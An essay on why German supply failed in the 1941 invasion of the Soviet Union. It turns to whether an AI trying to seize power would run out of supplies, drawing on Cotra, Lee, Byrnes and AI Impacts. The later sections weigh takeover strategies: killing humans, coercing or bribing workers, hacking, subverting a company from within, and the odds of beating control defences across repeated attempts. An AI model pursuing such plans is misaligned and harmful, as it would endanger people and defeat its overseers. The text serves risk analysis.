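Van Creveld argues that an army dependent on fuel and shells from home weakens as it moves away from its railheads, and this explanation fits other armies too. *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945* describes the Soviet advance from the Vistula to the Oder in January 1945, which covered 550 km against a failing enemy. Although the Soviets used little ammunition in the breakthrough, captured plenty of food and reopened a railway bridge over the Vistula on the ninth day, they had a supply crisis once heavy fighting began on the Oder. The Germans went almost twice as far in 1941, against stronger resistance. But distance explains the failure of the last attack on Moscow less well, because the ground was firm and more trains were arriving than at the start of November.

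Other historians consider Soviet resistance and reserves the main cause of the failure. Glantz (2001) estimates in *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945* that the Red Army had lost at least 2.8 million men by 1 October, more than the 2.7 million who had faced the invasion in June. It lost another 1.6 million by the end of the year. Between June and December, by his count, it raised the equivalent of 821 divisions and lost 229.

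The 821 probably include divisions that already existed. Megargee counts 401 Soviet divisions on 1 August, after the Soviets had formed 144 and lost 46, which implies about 303 at the start. Adding 821 to those would leave nearly 900 at the end of the year after losses, but Megargee finds only 343 divisions and 98 brigades in the west in late November. Even if the 821 include all 303 original divisions, the Soviets formed more than 500 new ones, over twice as many as they lost.

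Glantz also argues that the Soviet counterattacks of the summer, which the Germans saw as disconnected attacks, were attempts at a coordinated response. The August attack at Smolensk failed, but he credits it with persuading Hitler to turn towards Kiev. The Soviets lost so many men in the attacks of early September that these contributed to the disasters of October. The reserves therefore did more to save Moscow than the counterattacks. Soviet resistance also added to the German supply problem, because the Germans used so much ammunition in the defensive battles of August.

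The generals' memoirs blame Hitler, and Stolfi turned their complaint into a full historical argument. Walters, reviewing Stolfi's book in *Guderian's Apologist*, describes the book as an expansion of Guderian and Halder's case for going straight to Moscow in August. Hooker's *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, which follows Stolfi, adds three arguments about supply. Infantry marching 24 km a day and resting one day in seven could have reached Moscow by mid-August. The supply service supported a whole panzer group to Ukraine and back. And if Field Marshal von Bock could attack in October, with bad roads and short days, he could have attacked in August.

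Hooker's marching rate leaves no time for reducing the pockets, which occupied the infantry in July. He also gives the panzers 125 miles (200 km) left to cover, about half the distance from Smolensk to Moscow. But he makes a good point that most studies of German supply ignore the condition of the Soviet forces, since an attacker needs fewer shells against a beaten enemy. The detour through Ukraine left Guderian's group short of tanks, and Bock needed weeks of stockpiling and reinforcements from both neighbouring army groups before he could attack in October. Judging by the supply figures, Hitler's decision lost the Germans about a month of dry weather. That was a serious loss, but attacking earlier would not have made a Soviet defeat certain.

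Megargee considers the plan's most important flaw to be its assumption that the Soviet regime would collapse after an initial defeat. The Soviet state suffered such a defeat in the first weeks but went on fighting. According to *Barbarossa Derailed*, a history of the battle for Smolensk, Army Group Centre destroyed three Soviet armies and killed or captured more than half a million men in its first ten days, well ahead of schedule. On 3 July Paulus was already preparing for operations after Barbarossa, and on 23 July Halder expected to be in Leningrad and Moscow within a month and at the Caspian oil port of Baku by early November.

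Megargee sees racism as the only apparent reason why officers serving one dictatorship thought another so fragile. But War Department planners in Washington also expected a Soviet defeat within one to three months, and the British ambassador in Moscow expected the country to last three to four weeks. Stalin's purge of his officers and the Red Army's poor start against Finland had misled many observers. Racism better explains why the German command still believed the Soviet Union was fragile after August, when it had evidence of hundreds of unexpected divisions.

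Davie's *The Influence of Railways* places much of the blame on the German army's management of its railways. He argues that the army had no experience of long campaigns supplied by rail and refused to ask the Reichsbahn for professional help. The Soviets, by contrast, put their army's supply, transport and medical services under one headquarters on 1 August 1941. In March 1942 its head, Khrulev, also took over the railways, so he held the responsibilities that the Germans divided among Wagner, Gercke and the transport minister.

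The two armies also distributed supplies differently. German depots refilled all divisions more or less equally, to a standard level. The Soviet central authorities sent fuel and ammunition to the armies that were fighting and let quiet sectors go short. The same number of trains could therefore do more for a Soviet offensive than for a German one.

Bad management worsened the German shortage, but better managers did not end it. Davie finds that the Transport Ministry also did too little after it took over in 1942. As late as June 1944, Army Group Centre had to choose between bringing up ammunition and bringing up reinforcements.

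Many historians combine these explanations. According to HistoryNet's review, Stahel attributes the failure to stubborn Soviet resistance, mismanaged supply and unrealistic planning. The unrealistic planning matters most, because it made the other two so damaging. A staff that expected a long war would have had to provide stronger railways, reserves of men and winter quarters, or advise against the invasion.

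### Witnesses with reputations to protect

Much of the early evidence on German supply came from German officers. Soon after the war, the US Army's Foreign Military Studies programme interviewed transport officers such as Bork and Teske, and the supply officer Toppe. Their accounts played up the difficulties they had faced. Former railway officials then published histories that also described a struggle with a ramshackle and old-fashioned Soviet network. Yet *The Influence of Railways* points out that this network had carried almost as much freight before the war as the railways of the United States.

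Soldiers and railwaymen both found it convenient to blame the poor Soviet railways, and each group could also blame the other. Davie takes his account of the ministry's office at Brest, which had 60 men and no telephones, from the memoirs of a railway official named Hahn. He was probably the Hahn whom the Gestapo sent to a concentration camp in April 1942 after months of friction with the army. If so, he had good reason to be angry with the soldiers. His account may still be true, but the case against the army rests partly on its opponents' testimony.

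Supply officers could also make themselves look wise in their own accounts. Megargee recounts that at Orsha in November, Otto Eckstein, Army Group Centre's chief supply officer, warned Halder that supplies were precarious. Halder clapped him on the back, agreed that his calculations gave him reason to worry and said that war also took a little luck. The story fits what others reported of Halder at Orsha, but it comes from Eckstein's own record, among Wagner's papers, and it flatters Eckstein.

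The most useful evidence is what officers wrote in 1941 for practical purposes, such as train counts, fuel returns and reports on serviceable trucks. Halder revised his diary after the war, but he had little to gain by changing the number of trains that reached Smolensk. Glantz warns that histories based on German records tend to treat the Red Army as a faceless mass. Better German records cannot correct this bias, and for decades Soviet historians could not write freely about the Red Army's failures.

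### The American study of 1942

American analysts made the first attempt to measure the German supply problem. In the winter of 1941–42, the Office of the Coordinator of Information, a forerunner of the CIA, wanted to know whether transport had held the Germans back, because it might do so again in 1942. Its 166-page study, *The German Supply Problem on the Eastern Front*, appeared on 25 March 1942. The economist W. W. Rostow contributed to it. The CIA later published an account of the analysts' methods and the size of their errors.

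The analysts had so little information that they reconstructed the campaign division by division, largely from the *New York Times*. They divided it into eight periods and distinguished seven kinds of action, from inactivity and siege to heavy fighting and a major push. For each period they counted the division-days spent in each kind of action. Ten divisions in heavy fighting for six days, for example, counted as 60 division-days. They then estimated how many tons of food, fodder, clothing, weapons, ammunition, fuel and other goods a division used per day in each kind of action. They estimated that an infantry division in heavy fighting used 1,364 short tons a day, including 1,145 tons of ammunition. They multiplied these daily rates by the division-days to get the total need.

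For the railways, they assumed that the Germans had six double-track and, eventually, four single-track lines. Each double line could take 45 trains a day as far as the main supply bases, and each single line 15:

(6 × 45) + (4 × 15) = 330 trains a day

The analysts set aside 55 trains a day for troops, wounded men and soldiers on leave, which left 275 for supplies. These could deliver about 106,000 short tons a day, assuming that each train carried 480 tons and the railways used a fifth of the total themselves. The analysts concluded that the change of gauge had not delayed supplies, because 30,000 men could have converted 25,000 km of track in 20 days.

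The study compared supply needs with transport capacity and found that the railways fell short at the main bases in two of the eight periods. It found that they also fell short at the advanced railheads, closer to the front, whenever trains ran there at all, but that the Germans had enough trucks to make up the difference. It concluded that the German armies suffered temporary and local shortages but no general one, and that they used the quieter weeks to build up stocks for the next push.

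When the CIA's author compared the figures with Halder's diary about twenty years later, most of the important ones were far too high.

| | Study of 1942 | Halder's diary and other later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| German divisions at the start | 195 | 141 |
| German troops at the start | about 5 million | 3.2 million |
| German tanks at the start | about 7,500 | about 3,200 |
| Ammunition used a day, early August (short tons) | 66,000 | 8,200 |
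| Supply trains a day | 275 | 59 (September) |

Overall, the study overstated both needs and capacity by a factor of four to five. The worst errors were in ammunition. A year later General Paulus, surrounded at Stalingrad with the equivalent of ten divisions, asked for 700 tons of supplies a day by air. The study had allowed almost twice that for a single infantry division. Paulus was asking for a bare minimum, which explains only part of the difference.

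The conclusion was roughly right because the errors on each side of the comparison were about the same size, which may not have been pure luck. The analysts knew that the German armies had kept attacking until December, so an estimate that showed them starved of supplies since July would have looked wrong. This may have made the analysts more willing to accept a high figure for the railways.

The arithmetic matters less than their assumption that the Germans had replaced nearly all the men and equipment they lost. In fact, the armies had fallen to about half their original combat strength by the end of November. An army that shrinks by half needs fewer shells and less fuel, so deliveries can keep up with consumption while the army becomes too weak to attack. The absence of a general shortage is therefore poor evidence that supply was adequate, since replacement men, tanks and trucks would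 have had to travel on the same railways.

The study was more useful as a forecast. It warned that difficulties on the railways might delay or weaken the German offensives of 1942 in the north and centre. The Germans launched no major offensive in either sector that year, and in the south they began about a month later than the earliest dates the analysts had calculated. Hitler had come to a similar view by 19 November 1941, when he said that the objectives for 1942 beyond the Caucasus would depend on "the performance of our railroads".

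### With more trucks or better railways

Twice as many trucks would have made little difference in July, when the railways were bringing less than the existing fleet could carry.

In October, by contrast, more trucks might have brought the Germans to the edge of Moscow. If trucks covered half the planned distance each day, Army Group Centre's fleet could deliver about 6,700 tonnes to the front 55 km from the city, or 36 per cent of what Bock's 78 divisions needed. A fleet twice the size could have delivered some 13,400 tonnes, slightly more than the 13,050 that 29 trains brought to Smolensk, and met about 70 per cent of the need. The extra trucks would have mattered most in the second week of October, when panzer divisions were stopping for lack of fuel and Zhukov had fewer than 90,000 men west of Moscow.

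The real gain would have been smaller. Bock's two paved roads were already jammed, so more trucks would have slowed one another down. Doubling the army's whole long-distance truck fleet would also have used about five more trainloads of fuel a day, when the armies were already four short. The army was also short of tyres.

Better railways would have helped at other points. If Army Group Centre had received 29 trains a day from early August, as it did in September, it could have built up a week's stocks and attacked while the roads were dry. In the winter, with working engines and heated sheds, the railways would have brought up clothing and fuel, and the Germans would have lost fewer men and guns in the retreat. But more trains to Smolensk would have done little for the troops in front of Moscow unless trucks could carry the extra goods forward or the railhead moved east too.

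The 1942 campaign is a partial test of how far supply explains the failure, because better railways made a second long advance possible and it ended in much the same way as the first. After the Transport Ministry's repairs, more than twice as many trains a day crossed into the occupied east as at the end of 1941. Even so, Wagner reported that the railways could support an offensive by only one of the three army groups. *The Influence of Railways* recounts that this offensive covered 600 km towards Stalingrad and went on into the Caucasus, until the armies beyond the river Don depended on 24 trains a day over a makeshift bridge. The Sixth Army at Stalingrad sent its horses to the rear to save fodder, which left it unable to move, and the Red Army surrounded it in November.

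Better railways could not have made up for Germany's shortage of men. The CIA estimated that the army's whole replacement pool was equivalent to 11 divisions of 27,000 men, or about 300,000. That was less than half the number the Germans had lost by 1 November.

### If the Soviet Union had collapsed

An earlier Soviet collapse would have solved most of the German supply problem, since the trains that carried ammunition in August could have brought fuel and food instead. Against scattered resistance, the 17 divisions that Wagner thought he could supply as far as Moscow might have been enough.

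The Soviet Union came closer to collapse than its later victory suggests. Harrison describes how Stalin, demoralised by the first week of defeats, withdrew to his country house on 28 June and appeared to think that the colleagues who followed him had come to arrest him. On 7 October, according to testimony from Zhukov, he tried to secure peace by offering Hitler the Baltic states, Belorussia, Moldavia and part of Ukraine. Later that month, looting broke out in Moscow after the main government offices left.

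These episodes make the German expectation look less absurd, but they also count against it, because the Soviet state survived the destruction of most of its original army, the loss of its richest farmland and a panic in its capital. Losing Moscow as well might have brought it down. But a plan that required all these losses and still needed one more had far too little to support it, and German brutality made a collapse less likely.

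### Four conditions that made the attack run down

The German attack lost its strength because its supplies came from a distant base, carrying them used up transport, and captured goods could not replace them, while the defender grew stronger with time.

The evidence that the army depended on a distant base is very strong. *The Influence of Railways* concludes that everything the army needed except food and fodder had to come from Germany, including good coal for the supply trains and men to replace the dead and wounded.

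Transport also wore out quickly. According to notes in Halder's diary cited by the CIA, the army planned to start with 67,240 tonnes of heavy truck capacity, and a quarter of it was out of action by 10 July, less than three weeks into the campaign. At that rate the last truck would have stopped in early September. But the army still had 50,000 tonnes in March 1942, so repairs and new vehicles must have offset much of the later damage. The advance used up many trucks, horses and railway engines, but Germany could make up part of the losses as long as its factories and workshops kept working.

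In 1941 the Germans lived largely on captured food and fodder, but they took few railway engines and little fuel that they could use. The Germans left more behind in 1945 than the Soviets had in 1941. A Soviet tank army advancing to the Oder received 300 tons of supplies a day on captured German trains, at least 85 per cent of its daily use. How much an attacker can live on captured goods depends on what the defender has time to remove or destroy, and on whether the attacker's machines can use the rest.

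The growth in Soviet strength is the main reason to qualify the supply explanation. By Glantz's figures, Soviet forces at the front rose from 2.7 million men in June 1941 to 5.3 million a year later, while German forces in the east fell from 3.1 million to 2.7 million. Harrison finds that Soviet factories made about 800 tanks a month in the second half of 1941, up from 300 in the first half, and tripled their output of guns and mortars.

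The rest of the Soviet economy was shrinking, however, and steel output fell by as much as half. War production then faltered in the winter. Monthly output of the newer tanks dropped from 540 to 400, and by early January 1942 factories were making only 20 to 30 per cent of the planned number of shells. In a typical bad week that winter, the front lost a seventh of its guns. Although the Soviet forces in front of Moscow were weaker in October than in August, the Red Army gained men and divisions over the half-year as a whole. It did so by running down the economy that supplied it, and for several weeks it was unclear which side would be exhausted first.

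The same supply system had been enough in France in 1940 because the French gave up within weeks, before the trucks wore out or the depots ran low.

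## What an AI attacker would need to keep running

In 1941 the German army moved further and further from its supply base, but Germans still ran the mines and factories there. An AI attacker, meaning one or more AI systems trying to take power from humans by force or coercion, would depend on a supply base that its opponents run. If all human work stopped, grid electricity would probably fail within days or weeks, although computer chips might last for years or decades. To do without people, the attacker would need robots that could maintain power plants, dig mines and make chips. Forecasts of when robots will be able to do this range from within ten years to 50 years or more. Factories already use five million industrial robots, but few humanoid robots do useful work yet.

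### What AI systems use and who provides it

AI systems run in data centres on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so pumps and fans have to run constantly to cool them. Cables and switches connect the chips to one another and to the outside world. Technicians replace the parts that fail, and factories in many countries make the replacements.

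A post by AI Impacts, a research group, describes how much of this depends on people, who run the power plants and replace the many parts of the grid that can break. Advanced GPUs come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Its steps are spread across the world, and each has only a few important companies.

The table shows roughly how long each supply would last if everyone stopped work. Writers on AI risk have argued over the figures for the grid and the chips. The other figures are approximate and would vary widely between sites.

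| Need | Who provides it now | Time without human work |
|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Plant operators, fuel suppliers, line crews | Days to weeks |
| Backup generators | Fuel drivers, mechanics | A day or a few days |
| Cooling | Technicians, water suppliers | Minutes after all power fails |
| Networks | Cable crews, equipment makers | Hours to days after the grid fails |
| Spare parts | Factories, hauliers | Until local stocks run out |
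| Chips | Chip factories and their suppliers | 5 to 7 years, or decades |

These supplies depend on one another, as the trains, trucks and carts did in 1941, so an AI attacker could keep running only until the first of them failed. For example, a chip with years of life left is useless in a data centre without power.

The estimate that the grid would last days to weeks comes from informal online discussions, which are weak evidence, but there are good reasons to expect it to fail quickly. Gas-fired plants need a steady flow of fuel, and coal plants need people to keep feeding them from the stockpile. A nuclear reactor holds enough fuel for more than a year but normally shuts down if it loses its connection to the grid. Generation also has to match demand every second, and when several plants stop, others may disconnect to avoid damage.

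AI systems that controlled the grid's software might keep part of the grid running longer by cutting off homes and offices and sending the power to data centres. They would still need people or robots to clear fallen trees and replace burnt-out transformers.

### How long chips and solar panels would last

AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at five to seven years. Other writers on AI risk think GPUs can last for decades, especially if an AI that could not replace them kept them free of dust and well below their normal operating temperature. Part of the gap may be the difference between how long a GPU is worth running and how long it physically lasts, because data centres often retire working chips when newer ones do more with the same electricity.

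AI companies have installed most of their chips in the past few years. If chips last six years and most are now less than three years old, most would fail between three and six years after deliveries stopped. If chips last thirty years, nearly all would still work after two decades. Even six years is much longer than the German army's trucks lasted in 1941, when many broke down within weeks.

The power supply is therefore the more urgent problem. One solution is solar panels, whose cells can work for about 30 years. In one scenario from the online debate, all humans die, leaving one very capable AI that runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and remotely controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, build more robots from scrap and repair one another. Most home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could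 keep one running with car batteries and common parts, so a capable AI presumably could too.

Limited power would keep such a population small at first. If a data-centre chip and its cooling draw 1 kW, and a 400-watt panel averages 15 per cent of its rated output over the year, each chip needs about 17 panels, plus batteries for the night. That is roughly as many panels as a house might have on its roof. The largest data centres have more than 100,000 chips, and running 100,000 on solar power would take about 1.7 million panels.

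The population would eventually need new chips. It might make them with simpler equipment than today's factories use, such as electron-beam machines, which draw circuits with electrons. These machines can produce finer detail than the best commercial ones and are much easier to build, but they are so slow that matching a modern factory's output would take enormous warehouses full of them. Even some people who expect the grid to fail within two weeks accept that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chain, though slowly and with difficulty. They mostly dispute whether the AI would start with independent power and working robots.

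### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone for when AI would no longer depend on people. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. The population includes the chips, power plants, factories and robots that sustain it.

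By this definition, an AI needs more than ability. It might have the skills to maintain a power plant, but if humans had done that work until they died, there might be no robots at the plant to take over.

Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace everything that powers and houses their chips. At first they could make more copies of themselves by improving their software so that more fit on the same hardware. To make more after that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power plants. Cotra adds that long-term growth would require new technology, as materials ran short and the AIs' own industry heated or polluted their surroundings.

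In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and expects regulation, habit and physical obstacles to delay them by no more than a couple of years. This is more plausible for AI companies, which are already automating their research, than for mines and power plants. Cotra answers that AI companies could take over slower parts of the supply chain themselves.

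In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds in the automation of an industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without people, however badly. At "parity", removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left. By her account, no major industry has reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters have made farms far more productive, but without people to run them, farms would harvest nothing.

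Cotra thought that AI research was very close to adequacy and might reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems would learn physical skills from much less data than current ones need. Automating AI production, from mines to chip factories, would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in charge of them. A barely self-sufficient population corresponds roughly to adequacy in AI production.

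### Hands, repairs and tacit knowledge

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how hard that last step is. Cotra again thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gave it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he thought there was a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

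Lee doubts that robot bodies are good enough. The human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just enough force, which is harder for robots than dancing. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that engineers do not yet have sensors that can record what a skilled hand feels, so robots have little data to learn from. Others reply that robots may not need to copy the hand, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for what their cameras miss.

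Cotra suspects that the robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. If she is right, better AI could make existing machines much more useful without new hardware. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment for them, for example with bigger knobs.

Lee was more concerned about reliability. A prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. About six years before the debate, he had seen small delivery robots on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked well and needed no obvious breakthrough, but they had not spread widely, perhaps because of the cost of maintaining them.

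A robot population can maintain itself only if repairing a robot takes less work than the robot does between breakdowns. If each robot works for seven days and then needs two days of another robot's labour, including making the parts, repairs take up about 29 per cent of all robot work. If a repair takes eight days, the population shrinks even if the robots do nothing but repairs.

The people who run chip factories also know a great deal that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work before any attack, because demand for AI chips is growing faster than the factories' capacity. Cotra also argued that more capable AI systems could learn a new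 task by reading the manuals and experimenting, though they would do it badly at first.

AI Impacts argues that an AI could be confident of such skills only after testing them in practice, and that people could more easily notice an AI running a chip factory than tell whether it was lying about its goals. But if companies automate the factories for profit, as Cotra expects, they will do much of the testing themselves and see nothing suspicious in it.

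### Thousands of people or tens of millions

A population of AI systems could also survive with some human labour. Cotra and Lee agree that AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces well before robots can replace them. Lee thinks this might be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to cooperate.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers an AI attacker would need. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work, with perhaps only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee first put the number at tens of millions, then said he did not know whether it was millions or even hundreds of millions. He pointed out that the jobs are spread across the world. If a robot can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be in Chile for the other 1 per cent.

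Shift work supports Lee's argument. A site needs about five workers to keep one person on duty around the clock, allowing for days off and holidays. If the supply chain for AI had 10,000 mines, power plants, factories and repair depots that each needed one person on duty at all times, it would need about 50,000 people, however good the robots were at everything else. Cotra's figure of thousands of people would require either far fewer sites or sites that could run for long periods with nobody there.

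Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee did not dispute this. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number falls, because it affects how an AI might take power. An AI that needed tens of millions of workers would have to keep much of the economy running. If it needed only a few thousand, it might be able to coerce or recruit them.

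### Robots in 2026

Figures for humanoid robots are growing fast but vary by source. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted about 7,000 sold worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use. These were full-size machines, over 140 cm tall, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints the IFR's announcement.

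The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists other counts from 19,100 to more than 30,000. The highest count, above 40,000 for China alone, comes from a Chinese industry report described in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The counts probably differ in which machines they include, such as small models for homes and schools.

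Most of these robots do no productive work. IDC found that 69 per cent of shipments went to research and education, shows and government centres. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, explains that these centres collect data for training robots. The remaining 31 per cent is about 7,700 machines, some of which went to homes or trials. Research, shows and data collection took 83.8 per cent of shipments in 2025, so buyers are starting to use humanoids for other purposes.

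The IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that carmakers were each testing fewer than 100 humanoids. According to the IFR, most humanoids in use do specialised jobs and often need a person to control them remotely. If AI could replace these operators, many existing robots would immediately become more useful, which would support Cotra's view that the main obstacle is the robots' brains.

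Ordinary industrial robots far outnumber humanoids. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, over 80 times the number of humanoids sold, and that the total in use had more than doubled in seven years. These machines typically stay in one place and repeat a task, while people bring them parts and repair them. Lee expects this division of labour to last, because a simple robot and a person together usually cost less than a humanoid. He therefore regards the number of humanoids as an important warning sign, while Cotra would count any automation that reduced the need for people.

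Automation in chip factories is harder to measure. China's electrical and electronics industry installed 96,400 industrial robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), but that industry makes many things besides chips. Modern chip factories already move wafers between machines automatically. Lee assumes that most of the remaining human work is fixing machines, which is the work that depends most on experience. Cotra would like to know which tasks people still do at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips.

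IDC expects humanoid shipments to exceed 750,000 in 2030. If about 50,000 ship in 2026, production would have to nearly double every year to reach that. If it kept doubling, the total ever built would pass 100 million around the end of 2036, close to Cotra's ten-year forecast. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. But he starts counting only when a robot can match a human worker's abilities, and he does not think any existing robot does.

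### The industrial explosion

Once robots can build more robots, their numbers could grow much faster. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, describes three stages of this growth.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them and coordinates whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work would double output, better management would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again. Together, these would multiply output by 12, which they round to about 10. Workers would also have to accept constant monitoring, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that raising productivity might mean workers lose some freedom.

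In the second stage, robots replace human labour, and factories make the parts for more machines and factories. No single robot needs to be able to copy itself. The third stage uses nanotechnology, very small machines that might multiply faster because small things take less time to build.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. The first uses the output of American manufacturers, who each year add value equal to about half the value of the buildings and equipment they use. If they made only more factories and equipment, their capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The other method compares a robot's cost with the value of its work. A robot that worked day and night as well as a very productive person might do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.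 Allowing for the time and expense of building new factories, and for savings on human planning, raises this estimate to about a year.

The second method depends on robots that can do the work. According to IDC's figures, the average price of a humanoid in early 2026 was just under $30,000. That would give a payback time of about six weeks, but no robot at that price can do six people's work. The note also gives inconsistent times for the first doubling, about a year in most places and a few years at the end of one appendix.

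Growth would then speed up, because robots become cheaper as factories gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months and the next three take nine months. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds six years. If the first doubling takes three years instead, the limit is eighteen years, so the total depends heavily on the starting speed, which is uncertain.

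Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so the note suggests that robots might eventually double theirs in days or weeks at the fastest. Energy would limit their total number. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each.

Davidson and Hadshar call their note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions. To calculate the later speeds, they assume that factories, machines and infrastructure become cheaper as quickly as robots do. If chipmaking equipment, for instance, improved more slowly and nobody found a substitute, it would limit production of everything that needs chips, including the robots.

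## Whether an AI attack would reach a culminating point

An AI that attacked people before it had power plants, factories and robots of its own would probably run out of supplies, because it would be wrecking the economy that produced them. It could avoid this by living off the human economy for as long as necessary, or by waiting until machines could run industry without people. An attack meant only to destroy would need supplies for a much shorter time. Dependence on human industry therefore gives people less protection from an AI that is willing to wait, and very little from one that doesn't need to survive.

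### Killing the people who run the power plants

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of an AI takeover, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. A post on AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a war. If everyone died, the AI would soon lose its electricity and eventually its chips, so the post calls killing all humans "suicide" for the AI.

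The post describes several ways an AI might avoid this problem. The AI might practise running its own supply chain, at the risk of being noticed. People might even ask it to, for example by telling it to design a spacecraft that could copy itself, which is an obviously dangerous request according to the post. Or the AI might force or persuade skilled people to work for it until it had learned what they knew. But it would need the cooperation of engineers and operators all over the world, which in the post's view would be much harder to get than that of a small group of its own choosing.

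During the German occupation, local people did most of the work on the captured railways, some of them willingly. This suggests that an attacker can get a lot of labor from the people it has attacked. But the Germans still got too few trains even with soldiers there, and an AI without robots or human allies would have no one in the places it attacked.

AI Impacts assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore wants to survive. It accepts that an AI without such goals might destroy itself along with everyone else, as some human murderers do, but such an AI would also have less reason to seize power. One reader objected that the post never seriously considers how an AI would try to solve these problems, and so misses obvious partial remedies. The objection is fair. The post makes a strong case that an AI could not safely kill everyone today, but an AI capable of winning a war would presumably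 know this and prepare first.

### The dispute over logistics

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a new kind of AI that works more like the human brain than today's language models do. He thinks that once it does anything impressive, getting from there to superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) will take at most about 30 person-years of research. He also expects this AI to need very few chips.

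An AI that needed little hardware would be easy to supply, so it matters how much the first dangerous systems need. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that someone would use a far larger cluster to train a system that could automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. A system that needed such a cluster would also need the power plants that supply it.

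Another commenter on Byrnes's post argued that many takeover stories assume logistics would not be an obstacle. In this view, much of the estimated risk depends on a superintelligence being able to make and move things with almost no effort, for instance with nanotechnology that let its forces produce whatever they needed on the spot. Without such technology, the AI would first have to acquire chips and robots, which takes time.

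The commenter did not rule out nanotechnology but expected it to take at least a year of physical experiments. AI systems learned chess and Go quickly because they could play any number of games and lose without consequence, whereas a failed laboratory experiment uses up time and materials.

Byrnes replied that an AI would not need nanotechnology. Within days or weeks it could earn or steal a lot of money and break into computers around the world. It could then hire, bribe, persuade, threaten or trick people into working for it, to prevent rival AIs and to help it attack everyone else. If the grid failed afterwards, it could rebuild from scavenged chips and solar panels, using a few robots. He pointed out that Stalin had won control of a country with merely human intelligence and charm.

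The commenter answered that Stalin took years to gain power, started from a powerful party post and took over an existing state. In most successful coups, one group convinces everyone else that it is now in charge, and the power plants keep running. An AI that had destroyed society would have to build a civilisation almost from nothing. The commenter at first thought this would take at least 300 to 3,000 years, because the easily mined resources were gone and the AI would have little computing power, but they accepted that an AI with its own solar power could manage it eventually.

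An AI might be able to wait a long time if it had more chips than it could power. Suppose it had two million chips and could run 100,000 at a time. If each lasted six years in use and the rest kept well in storage, it could run them in 20 batches over 120 years. If each lasted 30 years, the store would last 600 years. The AI would also need spare panels and batteries. These supplies would be enough for a recovery that took decades, and perhaps for one at the lower end of the commenter's range.

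Byrnes's scenario is easier for the AI because he assumes, to simplify the argument, that every human drops dead at the start. If many people survived, they could smash the panels or hunt down the robots during the years when the AI was weakest. A slow recovery is safe for the AI only after an almost complete victory, which it would have to win before it had rebuilt anything.

The commenter cared most about the time this would give people. An AI that depended on a company's data centres could not simply escape, and would have to subvert the company from inside. It might also get only one chance. The commenter cites a test in which defences of this kind stopped 93 per cent of attempts. At that rate, an AI that made ten independent attempts would have a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If one failed attempt were enough to expose it, its chance of success would be 7 per cent.

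### A German army sent back to 1910

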